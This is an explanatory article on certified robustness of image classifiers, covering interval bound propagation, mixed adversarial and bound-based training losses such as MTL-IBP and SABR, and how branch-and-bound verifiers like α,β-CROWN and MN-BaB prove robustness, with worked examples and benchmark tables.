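# Why networks trained with mixed adversarial and bound-based losses need expensive complete verifiers

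## Certified robustness, cheap bounds and mixed losses

Certified robustness is a proven guarantee that a neural network's answer stays correct when its input changes by a small amount. Research on it grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, inputs altered very slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Many defences that withstood early attacks later failed against stronger ones, and researchers began to look for proofs that cover every alteration up to a given size. Such a proof comes from a verifier, a program that analyses the network's weights. On an ordinarily trained network, verifiers tend to be far too slow or too imprecise to prove anything, so researchers also train networks to be easier to verify. Among standard architectures, the best combinations of accuracy and provable robustness now come from mixed losses, training objectives that combine an attack with bounds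 that are quick to compute. At small perturbation sizes, only slow, search-based verifiers can prove much of the robustness that these networks have.

### The perturbation region and the margin

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier f takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and outputs a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The attacker may change every pixel value at once, each by at most ε. The images the attacker can reach form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, which is a box because ℓ∞ distance counts only the largest change to any pixel value.

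Researchers usually state ε for pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Image files store each colour channel in whole steps from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets every channel of every pixel move up to two steps in either direction, and ε = 8/255 up to eight. CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used for most results, has 3,072 values per image. Even at 2/255, the ball can hold 5^3072 different whole-step images. That number has more than 2,000 digits, so nobody can test the images one by one.

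Write y for the correct class. The margin at a perturbed image x′ is the score of y minus the highest score of any other class. The network is locally robust at x if the smallest margin in the ball is positive:

min over x′ in the ball of [ f_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of f_i(x′) ] > 0

Finding the sign of that minimum is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

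### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way round the problem is to compute a number that is certainly no larger than the true minimum and hope that it is still positive. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this by pushing a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. Each interval has a centre μ and a radius r. At the input, μ is the original pixel value and r is ε. A linear layer, which computes Wx + b, gives

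μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. This allows for the worst case, in which all the input errors push an output in the same direction. A ReLU, the activation function max(0, z), never falls as z rises, so only the two ends of the interval matter:

l = max(0, μ − r),  u = max(0, μ + r)

The new centre is (u + l)/2 and the new radius is (u − l)/2. After the last layer, subtracting the upper bound on a rival class's score from the lower bound on the correct class's score gives a lower bound on the margin against that rival. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, tightened this bound by folding the subtraction into the final linear layer. They estimated that the whole procedure takes about as much computation as two forward passes through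 the network.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) give a small example in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods. Take y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU's output in [0, 2] and y in [0, 2], which proves that y is never negative. These bounds are exact, but IBP's bounds are usually loose because it computes each neuron's interval separately. If two neurons never reach their maxima together, IBP still adds the two maxima. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, work through a toy network in which the wrong class's score is always at least 0.3 below the right one's, so the network is robust. IBP can show only that the wrong class leads by at most 0.6, which does not prove robustness. CROWN, a verifier that bounds the output by linear functions of the input, is usually tighter than IBP and slower.

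### Sound, complete, and three kinds of accuracy

A sound verifier never declares a network robust at an input where it is not. IBP is sound because its intervals always contain the true values, but it is incomplete, meaning that it may fail to prove a true property, as it did on the toy network. A complete verifier proves or refutes every property if it has unlimited time. The complete verifiers that matter most here, MN-BaB and α,β-CROWN, use branch and bound, which splits an undecided property into cases and bounds each one. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) treats certifying a truly robust input as a true positive, so a sound deterministic verifier produces no false positives, and a complete one produces no false negatives either.

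Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a stated verifier proves robust within a stated time. Adversarial accuracy is the share on which no attack tried has succeeded. True robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which the network really is correct throughout the ball, lies somewhere between the two:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy

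The second inequality can be strict even on small networks, because attacks miss some adversarial examples. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that a network classified correctly after an attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

### The adversarial loss and the verified loss

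Training lowers a loss, normally cross-entropy. If z_i is the correct class's score minus the score of class i, cross-entropy equals ln(1 + Σ exp(−z_i)), summed over the wrong classes. It depends only on these differences and falls as they grow. Robust training would ideally minimise the worst-case loss L_worst, the highest loss anywhere in the ball, but computing it exactly is as hard as verification. There are two substitutes.

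The adversarial loss L_adv is the loss at a point that an attack finds. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in the ball, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the ball and repeats. Since the attack returns one particular point of the ball, L_adv can never exceed L_worst. The verified loss L_ver is cross-entropy computed on lower bounds for the z_i, which IBP typically supplies, and it can never fall below L_worst:

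L_adv ≤ L_worst ≤ L_ver

Neither adversarial training nor bound-based training works well alone. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network used for most results in this field, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. With PGD training, it reached 88.67% standard accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, and 72.41% adversarial accuracy, but MN-BaB failed to certify any of the first ten test images in 1,000 seconds each. With IBP training, the network was easy to verify, but its standard accuracy was 67.49%, compared with 91.27% when trained without regard to robustness. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes IBP-trained networks as strongly verifiable but sub-par on ordinary inputs.

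Training with tighter bounds has mostly made results worse, even though it seems like the natural remedy. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to harder optimisation problems. Researchers therefore kept IBP but mixed its loss with an adversarial one.

### Two mixed losses

MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, is a weighted average of the two substitutes:

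L = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_ver,  with α between 0 and 1

In an invented two-class example, the attack finds a point with margin 1, the true minimum margin is 0.5, and IBP's lower bound is −3. Then L_adv is 0.31, L_worst is 0.47 and L_ver is 3.05. The mixed loss is 0.34 with α = 0.01, which is below the worst-case loss, and 0.59 with α = 0.1, which is above it. The literature calls such a loss unsound because the formula does not guarantee an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

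The useful values of α depend heavily on the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found that MTL-IBP gave the best trade-offs with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, and around 0.5 at ε = 8/255. At the smaller radius, the verified loss therefore has at most 1% of the weight, but it is often so much larger than the adversarial loss that it still affects the trained network.

SABR, short for "small adversarial bounding regions", comes from Müller and colleagues and mixes the two ingredients in the input space. It runs as follows:

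1. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1 and set τ = λε.
2. Run a PGD attack in the full ball to find a point with high loss.
3. Move that point, if necessary, to the nearest point within ε − τ of the original image, so that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the ball.
4. Compute the verified loss with IBP on this small box only.

When λ = 1, SABR is plain IBP training because the box is the whole ball, and as λ shrinks towards 0 it becomes adversarial training. One SABR experiment at radius 2/255 used λ = 0.05, which makes the small box a twentieth as wide as the ball. When λ is below 1, the loss is unsound because a worse point may lie outside the small box.

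The same comparisons include four related methods. CC-IBP averages the attack's margins with IBP's before computing the loss, while Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses. TAPS runs IBP through the first part of the network and an attack through the rest, and STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

Researchers disagree about why mixing helps. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023), which proposed TAPS, attributes the benefit to more precise estimates of the worst-case loss. On a small network, the mean error of SABR's estimate was a sixth of IBP's, TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's, and accuracy rose as the error fell. De Palma and colleagues tested this explanation by varying α and λ and comparing each loss with a tighter bound, obtained from 15 seconds of branch and bound per score difference. The most accurate estimate did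 not reliably give the best network. At 2/255 the better networks came from losses above the tighter bound, and at 8/255 from losses below it. Those bounds cover only 100 images, but this is the better test because it changes the mix directly within each method. De Palma and colleagues conclude that what matters is being able to tune the loss anywhere between the adversarial and bound-based losses.

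The benefit of mixing the losses is clearest in the CTBench results, for which Mao and colleagues tuned every method themselves and verified every network with MN-BaB. All figures are percentages for CNN7 on CIFAR-10.

| Radius | Training | Standard | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 |
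| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

At radius 2/255, MTL-IBP beats IBP by more than eight points in certified accuracy and eleven in standard accuracy. At 8/255, it gains only a tenth of a point in certified accuracy, though standard accuracy still improves noticeably. The evidence that mixed losses increase provable robustness therefore comes mostly from small radii.

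### An unsound loss does not make an unsound certificate

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, call SABR's objective an "unsound verified loss", but this does not make a SABR network's certificates doubtful. The loss only affects which weights training produces. After training, a sound verifier proves its result about the fixed weights over the full ball of radius ε, regardless of how they were trained. A certificate would be just as valid for a network trained on a meaningless loss.

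A low verified loss on an image means that IBP proves the network robust there or comes close to doing so. A low mixed loss does not guarantee that robustness can be proved with so little computation, because the network may be robust at that image even when IBP cannot prove it.

A bug in a verifier's bounding code can invalidate a certificate even when the verification method is sound in theory. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a benchmark for testing several leading verifiers for such bugs. The risk is the same whatever loss was used to train the network.

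### Training for a stronger verifier

Before mixed losses were introduced, researchers were already training networks to be easier to verify. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to have sparse weights and fewer unstable ReLUs. A ReLU is unstable if its input bounds include both negative and positive values. It may then act as either of its two linear pieces, and a complete verifier may have to consider both. Sparse weights alone made some intractable problems tractable, and stabilising the ReLUs sped up verification by a further factor of 4 to 13.

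IBP training, from the same year, took the opposite approach and fitted the network to the quickly computed bound. Gowal and colleagues checked most of their networks with an exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image, but this often lowered the verified error rate (100% minus certified accuracy) only slightly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the rate was 68.44% with IBP alone and 67.96% with the solver. The gap was wider at 2/255, with 55.88% for IBP alone and 49.98% for the solver. For a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a far larger image collection, they relied on IBP alone because the solver was too slow.

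*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced a method that trains on both CROWN and IBP bounds, reports from correspondence with Gowal's team that the 68.44% figure had required an extra loss on PGD attacks. Without that loss, the error was 73.52% by IBP and 72.91% by the exact solver. The new method's verified errors were computed with the same kinds of bounds used in its training. This was a reasonable shortcut for networks trained on bounds alone, since a stronger verifier could verify few additional inputs.

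COLT, which Mislav Balunovic and Martin Vechev presented in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, broke with that practice in 2020. Its verifier computes a convex region containing everything the network's inner layers could produce, and an attack then searches that region for points that would make verification fail. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the network reached 60.5% certified and 78.4% standard accuracy, compared with 54.0% and 71.5% for the best concurrent method. The proofs required a commercial optimisation solver, and ETH Zurich (2020) warns on its code page that certifying all 10,000 test images "can take several days".

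*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) introduced IBP-R, a method designed for branch-and-bound verifiers, which had improved sharply by then. IBP-R runs attacks over a ball at least 1.6 times the target size and adds a penalty, computed with IBP, on unstable ReLUs. Certified accuracy at 2/255 rose to 61.97%, with less than a third of COLT's training time. IBP-R and COLT both did poorly at 8/255, with certified accuracy around 28%. Later in 2022, SABR became the first of these methods to do well at both radii, with certified accuracy of 62.84% at 2/255 and 35.13% at 8/255 using the MN-BaB verifier. Kaulen and colleagues now define certified accuracy as the share of inputs that complete verification proves robust.

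## How branch-and-bound verifiers settle a property

Complete verifiers use the fact that a ReLU network becomes linear once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, because each ReLU then either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. The network's smallest margin is then easy to compute. A branch-and-bound verifier fixes these signs one at a time, and only where bounds that are faster to compute have failed. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) set out the general algorithm and showed that two earlier exact verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, were special cases of it.

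### The search step by step

A verifier receives a trained network, an image and a radius. It adds a final layer that subtracts a rival class's score from the correct class's score, so that the property depends on the sign of a single output. On CIFAR-10, each image has nine rival classes and so nine such differences, all of which must stay positive. The steps below treat one difference as the margin. A typical run goes as follows:

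1. Attack the network, usually with PGD or a close relative. A misclassified image inside the ball refutes the property and ends the run.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin with IBP, and with CROWN if IBP's bound is not positive. A positive bound proves the property and ends the run.
3. Choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two cases. In one case the ReLU's input is at most zero, so it outputs zero. In the other the input is at least zero, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged.
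4. Compute a new lower bound on the margin in each case. Drop any case with a positive bound, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
5. Run the network on a promising point from each remaining case, such as the point where the lower bound is smallest. If the network misclassifies it, the property is false and the run ends.
6. Go back to step 3 with every case that is still open. When none is left, the property holds.

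The verifier needs only the sign of the smallest margin, so it can drop a case as soon as the lower bound exceeds zero, even if that bound is still far below the true minimum.

The attack comes first because one forward pass can confirm a counterexample, whereas a proof has to cover the whole ball. Rounding errors complicate even this check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier editions of this annual contest accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample for the same property could in principle both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers ran every submitted counterexample through one fixed software version. A counterexample that met the output constraints only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned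 points, but it could no longer invalidate another tool's proof.

### The triangle relaxation

To bound a case quickly, the verifier replaces each unstable ReLU with something simpler. Suppose that a ReLU has input s and output t, and that s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The graph of t = max(0, s) has a bend at zero. The smallest convex region that contains this graph is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which three inequalities describe:

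t ≥ 0,  t ≥ s,  t ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

This is the triangle relaxation, also called the Planet relaxation after the verifier that introduced it. All three inequalities are linear, so finding the smallest margin they allow is a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. The real network always satisfies the inequalities, so the program's answer can never exceed the true minimum. The answer may be much lower, because the relaxation also allows combinations of outputs that the network cannot produce.

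A stable ReLU needs no triangle because its graph is a straight line over the whole input range. For an unstable ReLU, the triangle's area is −lu/2. De Palma and colleagues use the sum of these areas over the network as IBP-R's penalty on unstable ReLUs. They switch the penalty off for any training image on which the attack succeeds, since the property is then false and a tight relaxation can't help prove it.

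CROWN avoids the linear program by keeping only one lower line and one upper line per ReLU. The upper line is the sloping top side of the triangle. The lower line is t ≥ αs, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Starting from the margin, CROWN works backwards through the layers and replaces each ReLU's output with one of its two lines. It uses the lower line where a larger output would raise the margin and the upper line where a larger output would reduce it. At the input, the result is a linear function a·x′ + c that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. Its minimum has a simple formula:

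a·x − ε Σ|aᵢ| + c

Here x is the original image. The formula moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the function.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and the margin

z(x) = 0.6 + A − B,  where A = relu(x) and B = relu(x + 0.5)

The margin is 0.6 up to x = −0.5, falls in a straight line to 0.1 at x = 0, and stays at 0.1 until x = 1. The true minimum is 0.1, so the network is robust.

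IBP puts A between 0 and 1. The input of B lies between −0.5 and 1.5, which puts B between 0 and 1.5. The lower bound on the margin is therefore

0.6 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9

This bound combines A = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with B = 1.5, which requires x = 1. No input satisfies both conditions, but IBP discards the information that would rule the combination out.

The triangle relaxation keeps part of that information. With l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, the top side of B's triangle gives B ≤ 0.75(x + 1). The lower sides of A's triangle give A ≥ max(0, x). Together they yield

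z(x) ≥ 0.6 + max(0, x) − 0.75(x + 1)

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 0, where it equals −0.15. That is much closer to 0.1 but still negative, so this bound also fails. No convex relaxation that treats the two ReLUs separately can give a tighter bound from the same input ranges, because each triangle is already the smallest convex region that contains its ReLU's graph over that range.

Now split B, whose input changes sign at x = −0.5:

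- If x ≤ −0.5, then B = 0. The margin is 0.6 + A, and A is never negative, so the lower bound is 0.6.
- If x ≥ −0.5, then B = x + 0.5. The margin is 0.1 + A − x, and A is never less than x, so the lower bound is 0.1.

Both bounds are positive, and a single split has proved the property.

Splitting A would have worked less well. Suppose the verifier splits at x = 0, where A's input changes sign, and keeps the old input range for B. The bound is then 0.6 − 0.75(x + 1) for x ≤ 0 and −0.15 + 0.25x for x ≥ 0. In both cases its lowest value is −0.15, at x = 0, so the verifier has doubled its work without settling either case or improving the bound.

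Recomputing B's input range in each half would fix this. For x ≤ 0, the range shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5] and the bound rises to 0.1. For x ≥ 0, B becomes stable and the margin is exactly 0.1. But in a large network, updating every neuron's range after every split takes a lot of computation. MN-BaB leaves the ranges unchanged up to and including the layer of the split, and in the IBP-R experiments the OVAL verifier never updated any ranges. Since A and B are in the same layer, neither verifier would have recomputed B's range here.

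### From s splits to 2^s cases

Each split turns one open case into two, so s splits on every branch leave 2^s cases if none closes along the way. Twenty levels of splitting can produce over a million cases, and thirty over a billion. Some combinations of signs may be impossible. Splitting both ReLUs in the example gives four combinations, but no x satisfies both x ≥ 0 and x ≤ −0.5, so only three remain.

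De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use a network from the certified-training literature with roughly 230,000 ReLUs. Checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs would be infeasible at that size. Branch and bound succeeds when most ReLUs are stable from the start and most cases are resolved after a few splits. Both depend on how the network was trained as well as on the verifier.

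The method is still complete because, in the worst case, it splits every unstable ReLU. Each branch then contains no triangles, so a linear program gives its exact minimum. There are finitely many ReLUs, so the search must eventually end with a proof or a counterexample. This argument holds only for activation functions made of finitely many straight pieces. A sigmoid curves everywhere, so splitting never makes it linear.

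A verifier can also split the input box, for instance by halving the range of one pixel value. Bunel and colleagues found this very effective on small networks with few inputs. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so halving the range of one usually changes little. Splitting ReLUs worked much better for convolutional networks.

### α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, which a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads, came first in the 2026 competition. Its name refers to two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten CROWN's bounds.

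The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. In the example, CROWN's bound before any split is

z(x) ≥ −0.15 + (α − 0.75)x

and its minimum over the input range is −0.15 − |α − 0.75|. A slope of 0 gives −0.9, no better than IBP, and a slope of 1 gives −0.4. With α = 0.75, CROWN reaches −0.15, the same answer as the linear program. α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time without risking a false proof. It also optimises the bounds on neurons inside the network, since these determine the triangles.

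The β values deal with splits. After a split, plain CROWN replaces the chosen ReLU with the correct linear piece, but it still minimises over the whole ball, including points that the case excludes. In the case x ≤ 0 from the unhelpful split above, the bound is −0.15 − 0.75x. Its minimum over the full range from −1 to 1 is −0.9, at x = 1, which is outside the case.

The remedy is to add a term βx with β ≥ 0. Within the case, x is never positive, so the new term cannot raise the function and the result is still a valid lower bound. The function becomes −0.15 + (β − 0.75)x, and β = 0.75 brings the minimum back up to −0.15. Here β is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to build a constraint into the function being minimised. Earlier verifiers enforced split constraints by solving a linear program for each case. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) replaces those programs with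 bound propagation that runs in parallel on graphics processors, and reports speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude.

α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that the real network always satisfies but that some points in the relaxation violate. In the example, shifting a ReLU's input by 0.5 can never change its output by more than 0.5, so

B − A ≤ 0.5

The bound of −0.15 comes from the point x = 0, A = 0, B = 0.75, which breaks this rule. Adding the rule as a constraint raises the lower bound to 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and proves the property without any split. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN gets its cutting-plane methods from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, while GenBaB extends branch and bound to activation functions other than ReLU. For smaller networks, the verifier can also use mixed-integer programming, which gives each unstable ReLU a 0-or-1 variable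 to mark its active piece.

### MN-BaB and OVAL

MN-BaB relies heavily on constraints like B − A ≤ 0.5. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) call these multi-neuron constraints because each one links the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs in a layer. They argue that any single split improves the bound very little in a large network with many unstable ReLUs, so it can be worth spending more computation on each case to avoid a great many splits. MN-BaB takes its constraints from an existing incomplete verifier, gives each a multiplier γ, and optimises the α, β and γ values together by gradient ascent.

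MN-BaB also chooses its splits differently. Older rules estimate how much each split would raise the bound without accounting for the multi-neuron constraints. Active Constraint Score branching (ACS) uses the γ multipliers instead. A large multiplier means that the bound depends strongly on that constraint, and ACS picks the ReLU with the greatest total influence through all its constraints. Cost Adjusted Branching (CAB) then divides each ReLU's score by the estimated number of arithmetic operations needed to bound the new cases, so it can choose a moderately useful split before a better one that requires more computation.

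OVAL is a branch-and-bound framework that can use different bounding methods and branching rules. For the IBP-R experiments, De Palma and colleagues combined it with α-CROWN bounds inside the network and β-CROWN bounds on the output. Each case started from the multipliers found for its parent, which saves optimisation steps. They also introduced a branching rule, Upper Planet Bias (UPB), because the leading rule at the time needed several CROWN-like computations per split, and more in deeper networks.

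UPB reuses numbers from the bound that the verifier has just computed. The top side of a ReLU's triangle crosses the vertical axis at height −lu/(u − l), which is part of the relaxation's error. UPB multiplies this height by the weight that the bound puts on the top side, then splits the ReLU with the highest score. In the worked example, B's height is 0.375 and its weight is 1, so its score is 0.375. A scores zero because the bound uses only its lower line. UPB would therefore split B, which proves the property at once. Scoring every ReLU takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network, and De Palma and colleagues found the resulting splits comparable to those of the more computationally intensive rule.

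### How much MN-BaB's additions helped

Ferrari and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, β-CROWN and ERAN, which combines multi-neuron constraints with a partial mixed-integer encoding. They used the first 1,000 test images for the convolutional networks and the first 100 for three residual networks, whose layers have shortcut connections. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent. The MN-BaB column is for the version with both ACS and CAB, and the last column is an upper bound on the percentage any verifier could certify.

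| Network | Radius | Standard | ERAN | OVAL | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | 2/255 | 63.0 | 47.2 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 45.8 | 48.1 |
| ConvBig | 2/255 | 63.1 | 48.2 | 50.6 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| ResNet6-A | 1/255 | 84.0 | 45.0 | – | 52.0 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| ResNet6-B | 1/255 | 79.0 | 66.0 | – | 67.0 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| ResNet8-A | 1/255 | 83.0 | 11.0 | – | 18.0 | 23.0 | 70.0 |

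ERAN did best on the smallest network. It also reached the upper bound on two networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, certifying 73.2% and 78.6% of images. On a third, harder MNIST network, where the upper bound was 37.3%, it certified only 0.5%, compared with 17.6% for MN-BaB with ACS and 19.2% for MN-BaB with an older branching rule. Mixed-integer solving evidently works well up to some level of difficulty and fails almost completely beyond it.

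The paper's abstract reports certification gains of up to 28%, a relative figure for ResNet8-A, where MN-BaB certified 23 of 100 images and β-CROWN certified 18. A difference of five images is weak evidence for a general ranking of the two verifiers. The gap between 23 and 70 matters more, because those 47 images remained undecided after an average of six minutes per image.

All three residual networks were trained adversarially, without a bound-based loss. MN-BaB's results on them are far better than the near-zero figure for the PGD-trained CNN7, but the conditions were easier. The test radius was half as large, and the training attacks used radii four to eight times the test radius.

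A further experiment tested MN-BaB's components on ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B, which have the same architecture. ResNet6-B was trained with stronger attacks and was therefore more heavily regularised. On ResNet6-A, simple bounds without splitting certified 30 of the 100 images. Adding only multi-neuron constraints raised this to 39, and adding only splitting raised it to 42. Using both certified 47, and adding ACS and CAB brought the total to 55. On ResNet6-B, simple bounds certified 58 images and the full verifier 67. The full verifier thus certified 25 more images than simple bounds on ResNet6-A, but only nine more on ResNet6-B. ResNet6-B was easier to verify, but its standard accuracy was five points lower.

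The savings are clearer in the number of subproblems than in running time. Multi-neuron constraints reduced the number needed for a proof by two to three orders of magnitude, and ACS reduced it by a further one to two. Average running times improved much less, partly because many properties reached the time limit with every version.

### What complexity theory does and does not rule out

Deciding whether the ball contains a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, if a counterexample exists, a list of which linear piece each ReLU uses is enough for a linear program to find one in polynomial time. Bunel and colleagues credit the Reluplex paper with the proof that the problem is also NP-hard. Proving robustness means showing that no choice of linear pieces allows a counterexample.

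Branch and bound can take exponential time on these problems, but it does not follow that every complete verifier must. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states as a theorem that every complete verifier must. It argues that, on a network with s ReLUs and 2^s linear pieces, an algorithm that inspects fewer than half of the pieces could miss the one that violates the property. This argument covers only algorithms that go through the pieces one by one. A verifier can also read the network's weights, and a single bound can cover many pieces at once, as B − A ≤ 0.5 covered all three pieces of the worked example.

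Proving that no complete verifier can run in polynomial time would also prove that P and NP differ, because if P equalled NP, one could. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in November 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch.

Researchers have often based exponential lower bounds on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved assumption about 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each contain three terms. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of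 n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it. Both refutations have computer-checked proofs.

Any lower bound for verification that assumed the hypothesis has therefore lost its support. The bound may still be true, as Fortnow notes of such results in general in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). OpenAI's algorithm also doesn't imply a faster verifier. It gives nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables, and translating a network's arithmetic into logic would probably have the same problem.

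The algorithm has no practical effect in any case. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version of it will beat the methods that practical SAT solvers already use.

### Completeness under a cutoff

In practice, researchers stop a complete verifier at a fixed time limit. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban describe a verifier as a function that returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run, which a complete verifier can return only if it has a time limit. They observe that modern verifiers routinely enforce time limits on large models and so are not complete in practice. The competition rules define each problem by its network, property and time limit. In the IBP-R experiments, OVAL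 had 1,800 seconds per property and stopped early if it was likely to run out of time.

Stopping the search early does not affect soundness, because every bound found so far remains valid. The lowest bound among the open cases is still a lower bound on the margin. Suppose a verifier split A in the worked example, kept the old range for B and then ran out of time. It would have a valid lower bound of −0.15 and no counterexample, so the network would count as undecided even though its smallest margin is 0.1.

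## Why interval bounds fail on mixed-loss networks

De Palma and colleagues checked their MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with verifiers of increasing strength. IBP certified none of the test images. The better of IBP's and CROWN's bounds certified 51.35%, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%. The network is therefore robust on most images, but its intervals are too wide to prove this for any of them, because the training loss penalised width only lightly.

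### The penalty on wide intervals

Take a problem with two classes, and suppose that IBP puts the margin in an interval with centre m and radius δ. The lower bound on the margin is m − δ, so the verified loss is

L_ver = ln(1 + exp(δ − m))

The loss's slope with respect to δ is 1/(1 + exp(m − δ)), which is always below 1, so one more unit of radius adds less than one unit to the loss, however loose the bound already is. MTL-IBP multiplies this slope by α. De Palma and colleagues used α = 0.004 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255, so the most that one more unit of radius could add was 125 times smaller at 2/255.

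Even a penalty this small has some effect, because the adversarial loss shrinks as training succeeds. If the margin at the attacked point is 6, the slope of the adversarial loss is only about 0.0025, while the verified loss contributes a slope of almost 0.004 if its bound is still far below zero. Once a network resists the attack by a wide margin, narrowing the intervals becomes the main way to lower the loss further. CC-IBP behaves differently because it averages the margins before computing the loss. If a rival class still scores far below the correct class under attack, it hardly affects the loss, however loose its bound. This may be why CC-IBP needed a larger α (0.01) than MTL-IBP at 2/255.

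SABR reduces the penalty by shrinking the box. Consider again the network with margin z(x) = 0.6 + A − B, where A = relu(x) and B = relu(x + 0.5). Its true minimum is 0.1, but IBP's lower bound over the full range from −1 to 1 is −0.9. The margin equals 0.1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so an attack might return x = 0.5. With λ = 0.04, SABR then runs IBP on the box from 0.46 to 0.54. There A lies between 0.46 and 0.54 and B between 0.96 and 1.04, which gives a lower bound of

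0.6 + 0.46 − 1.04 = +0.02

The SABR loss is 0.683, close to the adversarial loss of 0.644, whereas the verified loss on the full range is 1.241. IBP's interval for the margin has a radius of 0.08 on the small box and 1.25 on the full range. Training on the small box therefore does little to narrow the intervals that IBP computes on the full range.

At 2/255, the published training recipes also weaken the penalty in other ways. SABR multiplies the ends of each interval by 0.8 before every ReLU. CNN7 has six ReLU layers, so this step alone could cut the width of the final interval to about a quarter. De Palma and colleagues instead strengthened the attack, running it over a ball of radius 4.2/255 while computing the bounds at 2/255. They took that radius from their earlier method, IBP-R, for which they had reasoned that a network is easier to verify if it is robust by a large margin, because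 this leaves room for some error in the bounds.

### How intervals widen with depth

If every input to a linear layer has the same radius, each output's radius is the input radius times the sum of the absolute weights in that output's row of W. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers multiplied the radius by between 10 and 100. Two layers at the low end of that range together multiply it by 100, before any reduction by the ReLUs between them.

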